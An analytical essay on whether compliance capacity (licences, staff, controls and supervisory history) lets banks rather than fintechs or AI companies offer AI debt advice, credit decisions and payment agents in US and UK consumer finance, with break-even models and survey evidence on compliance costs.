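# Whether compliance capacity decides which firms deploy AI in regulated consumer markets

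## What compliance capacity is, and which rules apply to which AI services

Consumer finance is the business of selling loans, accounts, payments and financial advice to individuals. Some of these products need a licence, nearly all carry duties toward the customer, and a regulator may ask years later why the firm turned down an applicant or let a payment through. Compliance capacity is the licences, staff, controls, records and standing with supervisors that let a firm offer a regulated product lawfully and show that it does. Incumbents, meaning established and supervised banks, insurers and brokers, have often had decades to build this capacity, while newcomers usually have not. Newcomers are either fintech startups (technology-led financial firms, usually not banks) or AI companies that add financial services to a general assistant.

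The gap matters more now that a single language model can explain how credit cards work, tell a particular person which card to pay first, help assess a loan application, or log in to a bank and send the money. There are three competing views on which firms will offer such services to the public. The first is that compliance capacity decides, because only firms that have it can offer the riskier services and defend them afterwards. The second is that newcomers can make up for a lack of it by renting a licence from a sponsor bank (a licensed bank that lets a fintech work under its charter), by staying just outside the regulated activities, or by automating the compliance work. The third is that control of customer accounts matters more than either, since a bank that can refuse access to an account can stop a rival's service however well the rival complies with the rules.

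### One request, four services

When someone with two credit cards, a car loan and a little in savings types "help me pay off my debt" into an AI service, the American rules that apply depend on what the service does next, and hardly at all on which model it uses.

A debt assistant might only explain that paying the debt with the highest interest rate first costs less overall than paying the smallest first. Few finance rules cover that, but the Federal Trade Commission Act does, because it bans unfair or deceptive practices in most of commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the ban against ordinary companies, and banks answer to their own supervisors for the same conduct. In July 2026 the FTC (2026) asked for comments on a proposed policy statement applying the ban to AI outputs. The FTC says it is targeting ideological distortion and state laws that, in its view, compel it,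 but the draft's wording is broader. As quoted in Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026), the draft treats companies as likely to deceive if they steer outputs "away from the objectives set by or reasonably expected by users". A debt assistant that favoured its owner's consolidation loan without telling users would seem to fit that description.

Now suppose the service asks for balances and interest rates and tells this person to put $600 a month on the store card. That is personal advice, and a different law applies. The U.S. Code's *Title 12* defines a firm as a "covered person" if it gives consumers financial advice on individual matters, such as credit counselling or help with debt management. Covered persons fall under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency for consumer finance, and under a ban on abusive practices as well as unfair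 and deceptive ones. The definition excludes publications of general circulation whose information is not tailored to one consumer's needs, but a chatbot that bases its advice on someone's card balances would have difficulty claiming that exemption.

Covered status subjects a firm to conduct rules but does not require a federal licence, so a newcomer can start giving debt advice without federal approval. But states have their own statutes on debt services. The Florida House's *817.801 Definitions*, in its 2017 text, counts being paid to adjust someone's unsecured debts, or to take the debtor's money and pass it to creditors, as debt management. The federal credit repair law also covers anyone who sells help with a credit record, though the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. § 1679a* exempts banks, credit unions and their affiliates. A startup that charges for advice on raising a credit score must therefore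 follow contract and payment rules that do not apply to a bank giving the same advice. The bank's exemption depends only on its charter, not on how well either firm controls its model.

Stricter adviser duties apply when the advice concerns investments. "Sell the index fund and pay off the card" is advice about securities, and a firm paid for such advice generally has to register under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 and act in the client's best interest. The regulator also changes, because Title 12 excludes securities advice by firms that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or a state counterpart already regulates. One sentence in a conversation about debt can therefore move the service from one regulator's jurisdiction to another's, which is awkward for a product that generates new wording each time.

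Of the four, credit decisions have the most detailed rules. If the service offers a consolidation loan and a lender decides on the application, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the CFPB's Regulation B bind the lender. They ban discrimination on grounds such as race, sex and age, and they entitle a refused applicant to reasons. According to the CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to give its decision. If it refuses, it must disclose the principal reasons, and these must describe the factors it actually considered or scored. It cannot leave out a factor that mattered just because the factor looks odd. If the refusal was mainly due to the age of the applicant's car, for example, the notice has to say so. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and the CFPB thinks that giving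 more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

A conversational service can trigger the notice duty earlier, during what lenders call prequalification. Telling a consumer what loan amounts and rates might be available counts as answering an inquiry, but saying that the lender would not approve a mortgage because of a past bankruptcy counts as a denial and requires a notice. A chatbot that speaks for a lender can therefore make what the law treats as a denial without anyone intending it. The commentary also lets an outside firm deliver the notice, and it protects the lender from that firm's mistakes if the lender supplied accurate information in time and kept reasonable procedures to prevent violations. An AI company can deal with consumers on a lender's behalf on those terms, but the lender must still be able to produce the reasons for a denial.

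Federal fair lending law has recently become less strict. On April 22, 2026, the CFPB removed the "effects test" from Regulation B and took the position that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability, meaning liability for a neutral rule that falls harder on a protected group (CFPB, summary at the start of *12 CFR Part 1002*). Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the rule took effect on July 21, after roughly 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it is unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB. The agency has also withdrawn its 2022 and 2023 circulars on credit denials by complex algorithms (Safchuk, Leonhardt and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence Models in Financial Services*,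 2025). Those circulars interpreted the duty to give reasons for a denial, which is set out in the regulation itself and remains in force.

Last, the service might act for the customer. *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, the trade group for American retail banks, describes a similar case, in which an agent is told to pay bills as they arrive, in whatever order best suits the customer's finances. Unlike ordinary autopay, which follows a fixed rule, an AI agent makes choices, and the customer consents to them in advance and in general terms.

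Different firms have different duties. The Bank Secrecy Act requires banks and money transmitters to verify identities, keep records and report suspicious transactions. An AI company that takes in the customer's money and pays the creditors is probably a money transmitter, which needs a licence in nearly every state. A company whose agent only gives instructions within the customer's own bank account may well not be one, but it is still subject to consumer law. The U.S. Code treats any payment processing offered to consumers "by any technological means" as a financial service. It exempts firms that merely transmit data, but not those that select or modify what they transmit, as a firm does when its agent picks the payee and the amount.

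Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, determines who bears the loss when money leaves an account wrongly. If someone uses a lost or stolen card or password to make an unauthorised transfer, the customer loses at most $50 if they notify the bank within two business days, and generally at most $500 if they notify it later. A customer who lets 60 days pass after the statement can lose more, though the bank must allow extra time for extenuating circumstances, according to the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations. The bank that holds the account must refund the customer, and this duty can also apply to a company that issues its own payment credential and agrees with the customer to provide transfers.

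But the protection covers only unauthorised transfers. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, a customer who gives someone, such as a family member or co-worker, a card or password and authority to make transfers is fully liable if that person exceeds the authority, until the customer tells the bank that the permission has ended. A transfer by someone who got the card or password through fraud or robbery is still unauthorised. It is uncertain whether any of this applies to AI agents, because Regulation E, as reproduced by Lexaris, defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation. An AI agent is neither, so the rule applies only if a court treats the company behind the agent as the person.

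Practitioners disagree about who bears the loss when a customer's AI agent makes a mistake. The Consumer Bankers Association thinks customers may bear it, while Lande (2026), in *New Reg E Liability*, warns that agents could dramatically increase what banks owe. Wells Fargo has already told its customers that they are responsible for their agents (PYMNTS, *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents*, 2026). But a bank cannot use a contract to make customers liable for more than Regulation E allows, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, so such a notice should bind only where the transfer already counts as authorised. Credit cards give customers a little more protection, because federal law lets them dispute charges for goods that were not delivered as agreed (Mondaq, *Authorizing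 Agentic Payments*), but this does not help someone whose agent paid the wrong loan from a current account.

### The same services in the United Kingdom

British law sorts the four services in much the same order but asks for a licence sooner.

| What the service does | Main UK rules | Main difference from the US |
|---|---|---|
| Gives general information | Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 | The competition authority can itself fine a firm up to 10% of worldwide turnover |
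| Advises on a person's debts | Debt counselling is a regulated activity | The firm generally needs authorisation from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) before it starts |
| Decides on credit | FCA authorisation, affordability checks, Equality Act 2010 | Indirect discrimination remains unlawful; data protection law lets applicants contest a fully automated refusal |
| Moves money | Payment Services Regulations 2017, Money Laundering Regulations 2017 | A specific licence exists for firms that start payments from accounts held elsewhere |

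Authorised firms must also meet the FCA's Consumer Duty, in force since 2023, which requires them to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. British authorities have shown no hurry to write separate rules for agents. Shaping Tomorrow's *Know Your Agent* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee described existing regulation as flexible and focused on outcomes. The comparison with the United States is useful because Britain requires a licence at an earlier stage. If compliance capacity keeps newcomers out, the effect in Britain should already be visible at the stage of personal debt advice, where an American startup faces only conduct rules and state laws that vary.

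### What compliance capacity consists of

A firm with enough money can buy some of this within months and cannot buy the rest at any speed.

Staff are the easiest part of compliance capacity to acquire. A newcomer can hire compliance officers, fair lending lawyers and former examiners, though a new team takes a while to learn a product and longer to gain the authority to stop a launch. Firms that investors want to back can also quickly raise capital to absorb penalties and refunds. Among newcomers, the largest AI companies have more of this capital than most banks do, while a small startup may have almost none.

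Licences take longer to obtain. Safchuk and colleagues, lawyers at Orrick, describe oversight throughout a financial company's life, from the first licence application through periodic reports, audits by partners and routine examinations, often with several regulators at once. Lenders, brokers, debt collectors and money transmitters may also need state licences. A company can buy a bank instead of starting one, but supervisors have to approve the purchase. In the meantime, a newcomer can pay a sponsor bank to operate under its charter, but it then depends on that bank's willingness to continue the arrangement.

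Vendors sell software for controls and records, but a firm has to build up the records itself. Regulators ask for evidence of which version of the model scored an applicant, who tested it, which complaints came in, and what the firm changed afterwards. Banks already run model risk management, the practice of testing, challenging, documenting and monitoring the quantitative models they rely on, and they can try to fit AI into it. A newcomer sometimes designs better logs than a bank with forty-year-old systems, but it can't produce five years of its own lending outcomes until it has been lending for that long.

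The supervisory relationship takes longest to build because it depends on past examinations and kept promises. A supervisor who has seen a bank fix three problems has some reason to believe what it says about a fourth. The only way to buy that history is to buy the institution that has it, and examiners will still want to get to know the new owners.

The value of that relationship depends on whether anyone is supervising. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (December 1, 2026) that the CFPB ended 83 percent of the examinations it had under way and dropped 57 percent of its enforcement cases. The agency has opened one new case under its new priorities, compared with a historical range of 8 to 56 a year, and its staff fell by almost 40 percent between January 2025 and July 2026. Banks still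 have their prudential supervisors, and states can bring their own cases. But the CFPB, the federal agency most likely to scrutinize a non-bank newcomer's debt advice, is now much less likely to examine it. Thin compliance is probably cheaper in the short run in 2026 than it was in 2023. Firms still risk liability, however, because a refused applicant has five years to sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and the next administration may staff the agency again.

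### Four things "deploying AI" can mean

People arguing about which firms will "win" AI in finance often conflate four questions: who builds the model, who holds the licence, who owns the customer relationship and who keeps the profit. The answer to each can be a different company.

Consumer Reports' *AI in Consumer Finance*, a market survey by the American consumer organisation, describes a supply chain in which one firm creates a model, another may train it on data from a particular field, and another packages it for the public. A bank's debt assistant, for example, might use a model from OpenAI or Anthropic and run on Microsoft's servers. Here the bank holds the licence and has the customer relationship, and the AI company is a supplier. Alternatively, a person might ask ChatGPT about debt and get a loan offer from a bank in the background. The AI company then has the customer relationship,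 and the bank supplies a licence and a balance sheet, perhaps at a thin margin. In both cases the bank has the compliance capacity, which secures it a place in the transaction but does not determine who profits.

Consumer Reports finds that AI reaches consumers mostly through incumbent institutions or widely used general AI platforms, and less through AI-native startups. It also observes that Amazon, Microsoft and Google earn cloud revenue from financial AI whether or not the products benefit consumers. A count of licensed firms would miss those earnings. Anyone who claims that incumbents are ahead or behind needs to specify on which of the four.

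### A version of the claim that could fail

A testable claim is that, among firms offering AI services to the public with equal technology and reach, the one with more compliance capacity launches earlier, offers riskier services and lasts longer. Saying only that compliance capacity matters is too vague to be proved wrong. Launch dates are public. The four services can be ranked by risk, from information through advice and credit decisions to moving money. Lasting longer means keeping the service open without a forced withdrawal, a ban or the loss of a sponsor bank.

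The claim is most vulnerable where some of its three predictions hold and others fail. A bank's large compliance department might delay every launch by a year but also prevent a scandal that would have closed the product. The bank would then launch later but last longer, and the claim would be half wrong. The claim would fail outright if newcomers with few compliance staff were the first to launch agents that move money and were still running them years later, while banks with the same models and similar numbers of customers offered only a chatbot that explains fees.

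Banks and startups can now license the same models, so it is fair to treat their technology as roughly equal, but their reach still differs. The biggest banks have the biggest compliance departments and also tens of millions of customers, so a bank's early launch may have nothing to do with its compliance capacity. Causation can also run the other way, because firms that survive have time to accumulate examiners' reports and records. Better evidence comes from firms whose capacity changed while their product and customers stayed roughly the same, such as a fintech that gained a charter, one that lost its sponsor bank, or a bank that came under an order restricting new products. If those firms' offerings do not change afterwards, compliance capacity did not determine what they offered.

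## The case that large compliance departments favour incumbents

In a 2014 letter, Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, told shareholders that the bank would have added 13,000 employees for regulation, compliance and control between the start of 2012 and the end of 2014. Some people argue that these employees give the bank an advantage, because a rival that licenses the same AI model cannot quickly copy its staff. Many bankers still talk about compliance as a cost, and *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) quotes Dimon's letter as an example of what regulation costs firms.

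Several proponents of this view sell products or services to banks. Brandon Carl of Smarsh, a compliance software company, writes in *Compliance is banking's superpower; that goes double in an era of AI* that banks have to preserve their business communications and search them for insider trading and money laundering, which nobody can do by hand. Carl says banks were therefore running language-processing systems on a large scale well before ChatGPT, and learned by trial and error to run AI reliably. *Is trust the banks' hidden advantage?*, published by the management consultancy Oliver Wyman in January 2026, focuses more on customers. It concedes that banks will probably never match technology companies on speed, but argues that people will turn to the institution they already trust with their data for serious financial decisions.

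The full argument has four steps:

1. Compliance is largely a fixed cost, so it costs less per customer at a firm with many customers.
2. Incumbents have already paid it.
3. What they paid for carries over to AI products.
4. Regulators and business partners trust a firm whose record they know, so an incumbent gets its approvals and contracts sooner.

### A break-even model

Some invented numbers help to show how much each step matters. Suppose an AI service that manages people's bills earns $10 per customer a year before compliance costs. A newcomer has to build a compliance department for it, at $5 million a year. A bank can use the department it has and adds only $0.5 million a year. Each firm breaks even when its customers' payments cover its compliance cost:

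break-even customers = yearly compliance cost ÷ yearly earnings per customer

The newcomer needs 500,000 customers to break even, and the bank needs 50,000. With 200,000 customers each, the newcomer would lose $3 million a year and the bank would make $1.5 million.

The newcomer needs ten times as many customers as the bank to break even, and changing the $10 earned per customer doesn't alter that ratio. If the service earned $20 per customer, both firms would break even at half the size. If identity checks and complaints cost each firm $4 per customer, the thresholds would rise to about 833,000 customers for the newcomer and 83,000 for the bank. The tenfold gap comes entirely from the bank's $0.5 million figure, which is based on the assumption that the bank can reuse nine-tenths of what the newcomer has to build.

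| Share of the work the bank can reuse | Bank's added cost per year | Bank breaks even at |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $0.5 million | 50,000 customers |
| 50% | $2.5 million | 250,000 customers |
| None | $5 million | 500,000 customers |
| None, and old systems add a fifth to the cost | $6 million | 600,000 customers |

So the result depends on the third step, carry-over. Even if the first two steps are true, the bank has no advantage unless its existing staff and systems are useful for the new product.

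In the model, a fixed compliance cost protects incumbents against startups but does little to stop a company that can offer the service to tens of millions of existing users. A newcomer that starts with 100,000 customers and adds another 100,000 each year loses $4 million, $3 million, $2 million and $1 million in its first four years, and breaks even in the fifth. Few small startups could raise the $10 million needed to cover these losses, but a large AI company could easily afford it. If the newcomer and the bank each had 10 million customers, compliance would cost the newcomer 50 cents per customer and the bank 5 cents, a small difference when each customer brings in $10.

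### How much of compliance is a fixed cost

Banks do not list compliance costs separately in their public accounts, so researchers mostly have to ask banks for the figures. The main American source is an annual survey of community banks (those with less than $10 billion in assets) by the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), the association of state banking regulators.

The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis has used the survey several times. In *Scale Matters*, Dahl, Meyer and Neely used bankers' reports of how much they spent in 2014 on compliance personnel, data processing, accounting and auditing, consulting, and legal services. Personnel made up more than 60 percent of the total in every size group. At the smallest banks it came to 5.3 percent of noninterest expenses (the costs of running the bank, excluding interest), and the share was lower at larger banks.

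A later St. Louis Fed report pooled three years of answers from more than 1,000 banks. According to CSBS's *Smaller banks have greater compliance burden, according to St. Louis Fed Report*, compliance accounted for nearly 10 percent of noninterest expenses at banks with under $100 million in assets, and just over 5 percent at banks with $1 billion to $10 billion. The average was about 7 percent.

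These figures show that compliance is only partly a fixed cost, although people often cite figures like them as proof that it is fixed. The larger banks in that comparison have at least ten times the assets of the smaller ones. If their running costs are also about ten times as high, a wholly fixed compliance cost would fall from 10 percent of expenses to 1 percent, but it fell only to 5 percent. If compliance spending is split into a fixed sum and a part that grows in proportion to the bank's size, the fixed sum is roughly half of the total at the smallest banks and a tenth at the larger ones. Some of the growth may come from extra rules for bigger banks rather than extra customers, but it still adds to their costs.

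The most thorough recent study is *Do Banking Regulations Disproportionately Impact Smaller Community Banks?* by Siems (2025), a CSBS economist. Siems matched survey answers from 2015 to 2024, with between 370 and 606 banks responding each year, to the banks' financial reports. Siems then compared the smallest quarter of banks with the largest quarter. In 2024, the smallest quarter had less than $188 million in assets each, and the largest had more than $922 million.

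Depending on the year, compliance accounted for 11.0 to 15.5 percent of personnel spending at the smallest banks and 5.6 to 9.6 percent at the largest. For data processing, the ranges were 16.5 to 22.4 percent and 10.1 to 14.0 percent. The gap was widest in consulting, where the smallest banks attributed 49 to 64 percent of their spending to compliance and the largest 19 to 30 percent. Accounting and auditing followed the same pattern. Legal costs were the exception. The smallest banks reported a higher share every year, but the difference was statistically significant only in 2017.

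These are bankers' own estimates, and bankers have a reason to estimate high when regulators ask what regulation costs them. The survey also measures compliance as a share of each type of spending, so a small bank that hires consultants for almost nothing except compliance will report a very high share even if it spends little on them. The consulting gap therefore probably overstates the difference in burden, but the gap was in the same direction in every year and every category.

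Even the "large" banks in all these surveys are small compared with JPMorgan Chase. Inside Mortgage Finance's *Smaller Banks Face Largest Proportional Regulatory Burden* describes a CFPB study that covered a wider range, from under $1 billion in assets to over $100 billion. The banks with less than $1 billion again had the highest compliance costs relative to operating expenses. But the CFPB studied only seven banks and looked only at the rules on deposits.

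### Whether it carries over to AI products

The second step, that incumbents have already paid for compliance, needs rewording before anyone can test it. Incumbents pay for a compliance department every year, but they spread its cost across many products. Congress passed a law in 2009 that limited the fees and practices of credit card issuers. Trebbi and colleagues found that the share of wages spent on compliance then rose sharply at card issuers, which already had compliance departments, while it stayed roughly flat at other non-bank lenders.

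Economists call that an economy of scope: a firm that already makes one thing can add another more cheaply than a new firm could. The studies of community banks instead measure economies of scale, or whether a bigger bank pays proportionally less. Even if Siems's figures are exactly right, an AI service might still require new staff, tests and records. Nobody appears to have measured what it costs a bank, compared with a newcomer, to make one additional AI product compliant, so the $0.5 million in the model is a guess.

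In the 2025 edition of the survey, CSBS (2025) asked 268 banks what they spent their compliance money on. On average, 27 percent went on safety and soundness, meaning the rules that keep a bank solvent and well run, 25 percent on preventing money laundering, and 23 percent on consumer protection. A newcomer that only advises people on their debts has no deposits to keep safe and no transfers to screen, so it can skip about half of what a bank pays for. That half gives the bank no advantage when it launches an advice service. An agent that moves money, however, most needs money-laundering controls, fraud teams and refund procedures. Existing compliance capacity should therefore help incumbents most with the riskiest services, as their case predicts, and only a little with advice.

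Carl's example of message surveillance partly applies to chatbots. A bank that stores and searches millions of employee emails could presumably do the same with a chatbot's conversations, and would know how to produce them for an examiner. But surveillance finds an employee's misconduct after the event, when there is often still time to stop a trade or discipline someone. A chatbot may give wrong advice to thousands of customers before anyone reads a transcript. Preventing that takes testing before launch, and experience in searching emails does not help much with testing.

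An existing department can also hold a product back. Staff whose careers depend on avoiding trouble with examiners have little reason to approve something new, and old core systems may not give an AI service the data it needs. Even Oliver Wyman, which argues for banks, says many are cautious about moving AI from internal work to direct contact with customers, because payments and lending leave almost no room for error. KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026) found banks planning tighter guardrails over the next 6 to 12 months, particularly for customer-facing and high-risk uses. Leaders also reported mixed reactions among employees, with resistance linked to skills gaps and worries about job security.

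Smaller banks describe similar difficulties. Respondents to the 2025 CSBS survey rated every aspect of introducing new technology as harder than the year before. In CSBS's *Annual Survey of Community Banks* (2026), about 53 percent said they were piloting AI or using it in limited ways in particular functions. The banks ranked technology and its costs second among their internal risks, after cybersecurity. But unless startups are asked the same questions, it is hard to know whether banks are slower because of compliance, old computers or a shortage of engineers.

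In the model, a bank that would have had 200,000 customers in its first year loses $1.5 million in profit if it launches a year late, three times what it adds to its compliance budget. How much of that delay comes from the way banks approve models depends on the particular rules. Whatever the cause, the delay could cancel much of the saving, and people who make the incumbents' argument admit that there is a delay.

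### Whether partners prefer a known record

Supporters of the argument mostly cite customer surveys as evidence for its fourth step. Oliver Wyman found that people trusted banks with their personal data more than they trusted health care providers, government, technology platforms or AI developers. It also found that 85 percent would share more data with their bank if they could see what AI would do for them, and that 42 percent would not trust an AI agent to carry out transactions.

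The last figure is less helpful to banks than it looks, because it covers AI agents in general, including a bank's own. Survey answers about trust are a weak guide to what people will do once a service is convenient. The respondents were also customers, whereas the fourth step is about regulators and business partners.

There is better evidence on business partners, though it comes from outside finance. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a law on handling personal data, took effect on May 25, 2018. The law made it riskier for websites to share visitors' data with their vendors, the outside firms that supply advertising, video hosting or visitor counts. Fines could reach 4 percent of a company's global revenue. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) studied which vendors websites then dropped. They visited more than 27,000 popular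 sites repeatedly during 2018, appearing as a user in France, and recorded the vendors each site connected to.

One week after the law took effect, the sites were using 15 percent fewer vendors. They tended to keep the biggest, so vendor concentration rose by 17 percent, mainly because Google and Facebook gained relative share. The rise did not depend on whether a site asked its visitors for consent, which suggests that the websites, rather than their users, were choosing the vendors. In *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that concentration increased. In their data, even sites with audiences outside the EU, which the law did not bind, reduced their connections to vendors.

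But by the end of 2018, both the number of vendors and their concentration had returned to their levels from before the law. The main exception was advertising, where concentration had risen by 25.3 percent in the first week and was still up 6.3 percent at the end of the year. Regulators criticised advertising vendors more than any others, yet did not fine anyone in the industry until the end of 2020. Johnson and colleagues are cautious about the results for the longer period, because websites had been adding vendors for years and would probably have added more in 2018 even without the law.

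A bank choosing an AI supplier, or a payment network deciding whose agents to admit, is in roughly the same position as those websites. If it behaves as they did, it will favour large, familiar firms when a rule is new and frightening, and relax that preference if nobody enforces the rule. That gives some support to the fourth step, but the preference could help Google or OpenAI as easily as it could help a bank. The vendors that gained from the GDPR were two technology companies that privacy regulators already distrusted. Websites may have kept them because they seemed legally safer or just because their products were better, and Johnson and colleagues cannot fully separate the two explanations.

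### Small, medium and large firms

Trebbi and colleagues studied firms across the whole American economy and found that the burden of compliance does not simply fall as firms get larger. From a government database of 19,636 job tasks, they identified 829 that concern regulation. They combined these with wage data for 2002 to 2014 from a Bureau of Labor Statistics survey of about 1.2 million workplaces to estimate how much of each firm's wage bill goes on complying with rules. By this method, a compliance officer spends about 34 percent of working time directly on regulation, and most other employees spend little or none.

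The average firm spent 1.34 percent of its wages on compliance by the narrowest definition. The share was about 1.1 percent at the smallest firms, rose to about 1.67 percent at firms with around 500 employees, and then fell again. The peak share was 47 percent higher than the share at the smallest firms and 18 percent higher than the share at the largest. The share also rises and then falls with firm size when the data cover only finance.

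The compliance burden rises with firm size up to about 500 employees because many rules exempt small firms or apply to them in a lighter form, and a growing firm loses those exemptions one after another. Trebbi and colleagues separated tasks that respond to new rules from tasks that respond to tougher enforcement, and the first group explained 97 percent of the difference between the smallest firms and those at the peak. They found no sign that inspectors' leniency toward small firms mattered much. The burden falls beyond 500 employees because larger firms can afford specialists who do only compliance work and do it more efficiently. The role of these specialists nearly triples between firms with 50 employees and firms with 5,000.

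This seems to contradict the surveys of community banks. Most banks with under $1 billion in assets have far fewer than 500 employees, so they are on the part of the curve where the burden should rise with size, yet their burden falls. The most likely explanation is the charter. A bank with 20 employees still has to deal with examiners, money-laundering rules and audits, and its small size is a handicap because it has less business to spread the cost over. A mortgage broker or software startup with 20 employees avoids most of these requirements, so it benefits from being small.

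For AI services, this puts the smallest newcomers and the smallest banks in nearly opposite positions. A 20-person startup that explains debts to consumers has few rules to follow and little to fear from a bank's compliance department. A 20-person bank has the licence that the startup lacks, but only a small compliance department. Mark Packard of Central Bank in Provo, Utah, told CSBS that the bank does not have "a massive compliance area", yet even it employs four people full-time and one part-time on compliance. A bank like that could lawfully launch an AI lending service, but would probably have to buy most of the necessary expertise.

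Mid-sized firms have the hardest time because they are too big for the exemptions and too small to employ many specialists. A successful fintech reaches roughly this size after a few years of growth. Banks in this position often merge or pool their resources. In the 2025 CSBS survey, 12 percent of banks (only about 30) had seriously considered an offer to buy them in the previous year, twice the share in 2024. Their most common reason was that they could not achieve economies of scale. River Run Bancorp in Massachusetts owns three banks with combined assets of about $3.7 billion. It runs credit, technology and other back-office work centrally so that it can hire people and buy technology as a $5 billion bank would.

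The largest firms spend about 1.4 percent of wages on compliance, compared with 1.67 percent for mid-sized firms. That saving, roughly a quarter of one percent of the wage bill, is far smaller than the tenfold gap in the model. It comes from being able to employ specialists, so a very large AI company can have it as well as a very large bank.

The case for incumbents is most plausible when it rests on the one-time cost of learning the rules, building the systems and getting to know the regulators. Trebbi and colleagues do not measure this cost separately, but they note that it may be a substantial barrier. A bank with a large compliance department has already spent the time and money to set up for lending and payments, while a newcomer has to do so before its first customer signs up. The department therefore probably helps most against a mid-sized fintech that wants to lend or move money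 in its own name. It helps very little against a startup that only gives advice. For an AI company with enough money to wait, setting up will be more of a delay than a barrier.

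## The case that newcomers can rent, avoid or automate compliance

In the break-even model, the newcomer had to spend $5 million a year on its own compliance department before it could offer a bill-paying service. Real newcomers can also rent a licensed bank's charter, offer only the lightly regulated part of the service, get a charter themselves, or have AI do much of the compliance work. Many combine these options, starting with the cheapest and moving on to others as they grow.

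### Renting a bank's charter

For accounts, customers typically download the fintech's app and see its brand, while the sponsor bank holds their money and issues their debit cards. For loans, the fintech takes the application and may run the scoring model, but the bank formally makes the loan and often sells it within days to the fintech or to investors. The credit card startup Mission Lane relies on two partner banks in this way, according to American Banker's *Fintechs asking for, and receiving, bank charters in 2026* (2026). Federal law generally lets a bank charge borrowers in other states the interest rates its home state allows, so a fintech that lends through one bank in Utah can offer much the same loan across the country.

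The bank remains answerable to its supervisors for whatever happens under its charter. Federal bank regulators repeated in joint guidance in 2023 that handing a task to another firm does not reduce a bank's responsibility for it. The fintech also has its own duties under consumer law.

| Task | Who usually does the work | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Checking identities and reporting suspicious payments | The fintech collects documents; the bank sets the rules and files the reports | The bank |
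| Giving reasons for a refused loan | The fintech sends the notice | The bank, as the lender |
| Refunding unauthorised transfers | The fintech takes the complaint | The bank that holds the account |
| Advertising and chatbot answers | The fintech writes them; the bank reviews them | Both |

Contracts then move much of the cost back to the fintech. The sponsor bank usually requires the fintech to reimburse it for fraud losses and fines, and may hold some of the fintech's cash as security. This protects the bank only as long as the fintech can pay.

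Sponsors may charge a fee per account or payment, usually with a monthly minimum, and may keep part of the interest on deposits or loans. They can also share interchange, the cut of each card purchase that goes to the customer's bank, with the fintech. Federal law caps debit card interchange for banks with $10 billion or more in assets, so smaller banks earn more per purchase and have more to share. Much of the sponsor's price is therefore income the fintech never receives, which can make renting look almost free at first.

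To add renting to the model, suppose the newcomer spends $0.5 million a year on setting up and running its link to the sponsor, and pays the sponsor $4 per customer. It keeps $6 of the $10 that each customer brings in, so it breaks even at about 83,000 customers instead of 500,000. Renting stays cheaper than building up to this number of customers:

crossover = (yearly cost of building − yearly cost of the link) ÷ sponsor's fee per customer

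With these figures, the crossover is $4.5 million ÷ $4, or 1.125 million customers.

Renting turns most of a fixed cost into a cost per customer. This undermines the incumbents' argument in the case where it seemed strongest, that of small startups that can't afford years of losses. But the newcomer still pays $4 for every customer. With a million customers each, the newcomer would make $5.5 million a year and the bank $9.5 million. If the sponsor raised its fee to $6, the newcomer would need 125,000 customers to break even.

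The sponsor can also leave, perhaps because a supervisor has criticised it over a different fintech or because its new chief executive dislikes the business. When an arrangement collapses, customers can lose access to their money. Upstart, an online lender that uses AI to assess applicants, has reduced this risk by working with more than 100 banks and credit unions. That is fairly easy for a lending marketplace but harder for a service that pays bills from an account, because moving the account means giving every customer a new account number.

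### Staying on the lightly regulated side

The cheapest way for a newcomer to comply with a rule is to avoid the activities it covers. For example, a debt assistant can read a customer's balances, recommend which card to pay, and send the customer to the bank's app to make the payment. A newcomer that offers only this service needs no money transmitter licence. OpenAI has similarly kept ChatGPT's finance service read-only.

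A newcomer that stops at advice also gives up interest from lending and interchange from payments, leaving it with subscriptions and referral fees. If this halves its compliance cost to $2.5 million but reduces its earnings from $10 to $4 per customer, it needs 625,000 customers to break even, compared with 500,000 for the full service. Avoiding regulation helps only if it cuts compliance costs by a larger percentage than income. Relying on referral fees also gives the newcomer a reason to recommend the loan that pays it most, and many states license loan brokers.

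A newcomer that wants to lend or move money without a bank can collect state licences instead. It may have to deal with up to fifty regulators, but each usually asks for less than a bank supervisor would. Wise, a British payments company, operates in the United States through a licensed money transmitter. In July 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal agency that charters national banks, refused Wise's application for a trust bank. Orrick's *OCC denies national trust bank charter application over alleged BSA/AML deficiencies* (2026) explains that, less than a month after Wise applied, several states reached a public settlement with the money transmitter over its anti-money-laundering controls, with a $4.2 million penalty. The OCC reasoned that a group that had apparently failed to meet the lighter rules for money transmitters could hardly show it would meet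 the stricter ones for banks.

The state route therefore leaves a record that can help or hurt later. The OCC also examined the whole group, because the new bank would be a "small aspect of a larger enterprise". If an AI company applied, the OCC would likewise examine its main business along with its plans for a bank.

### Mortgages after the financial crisis

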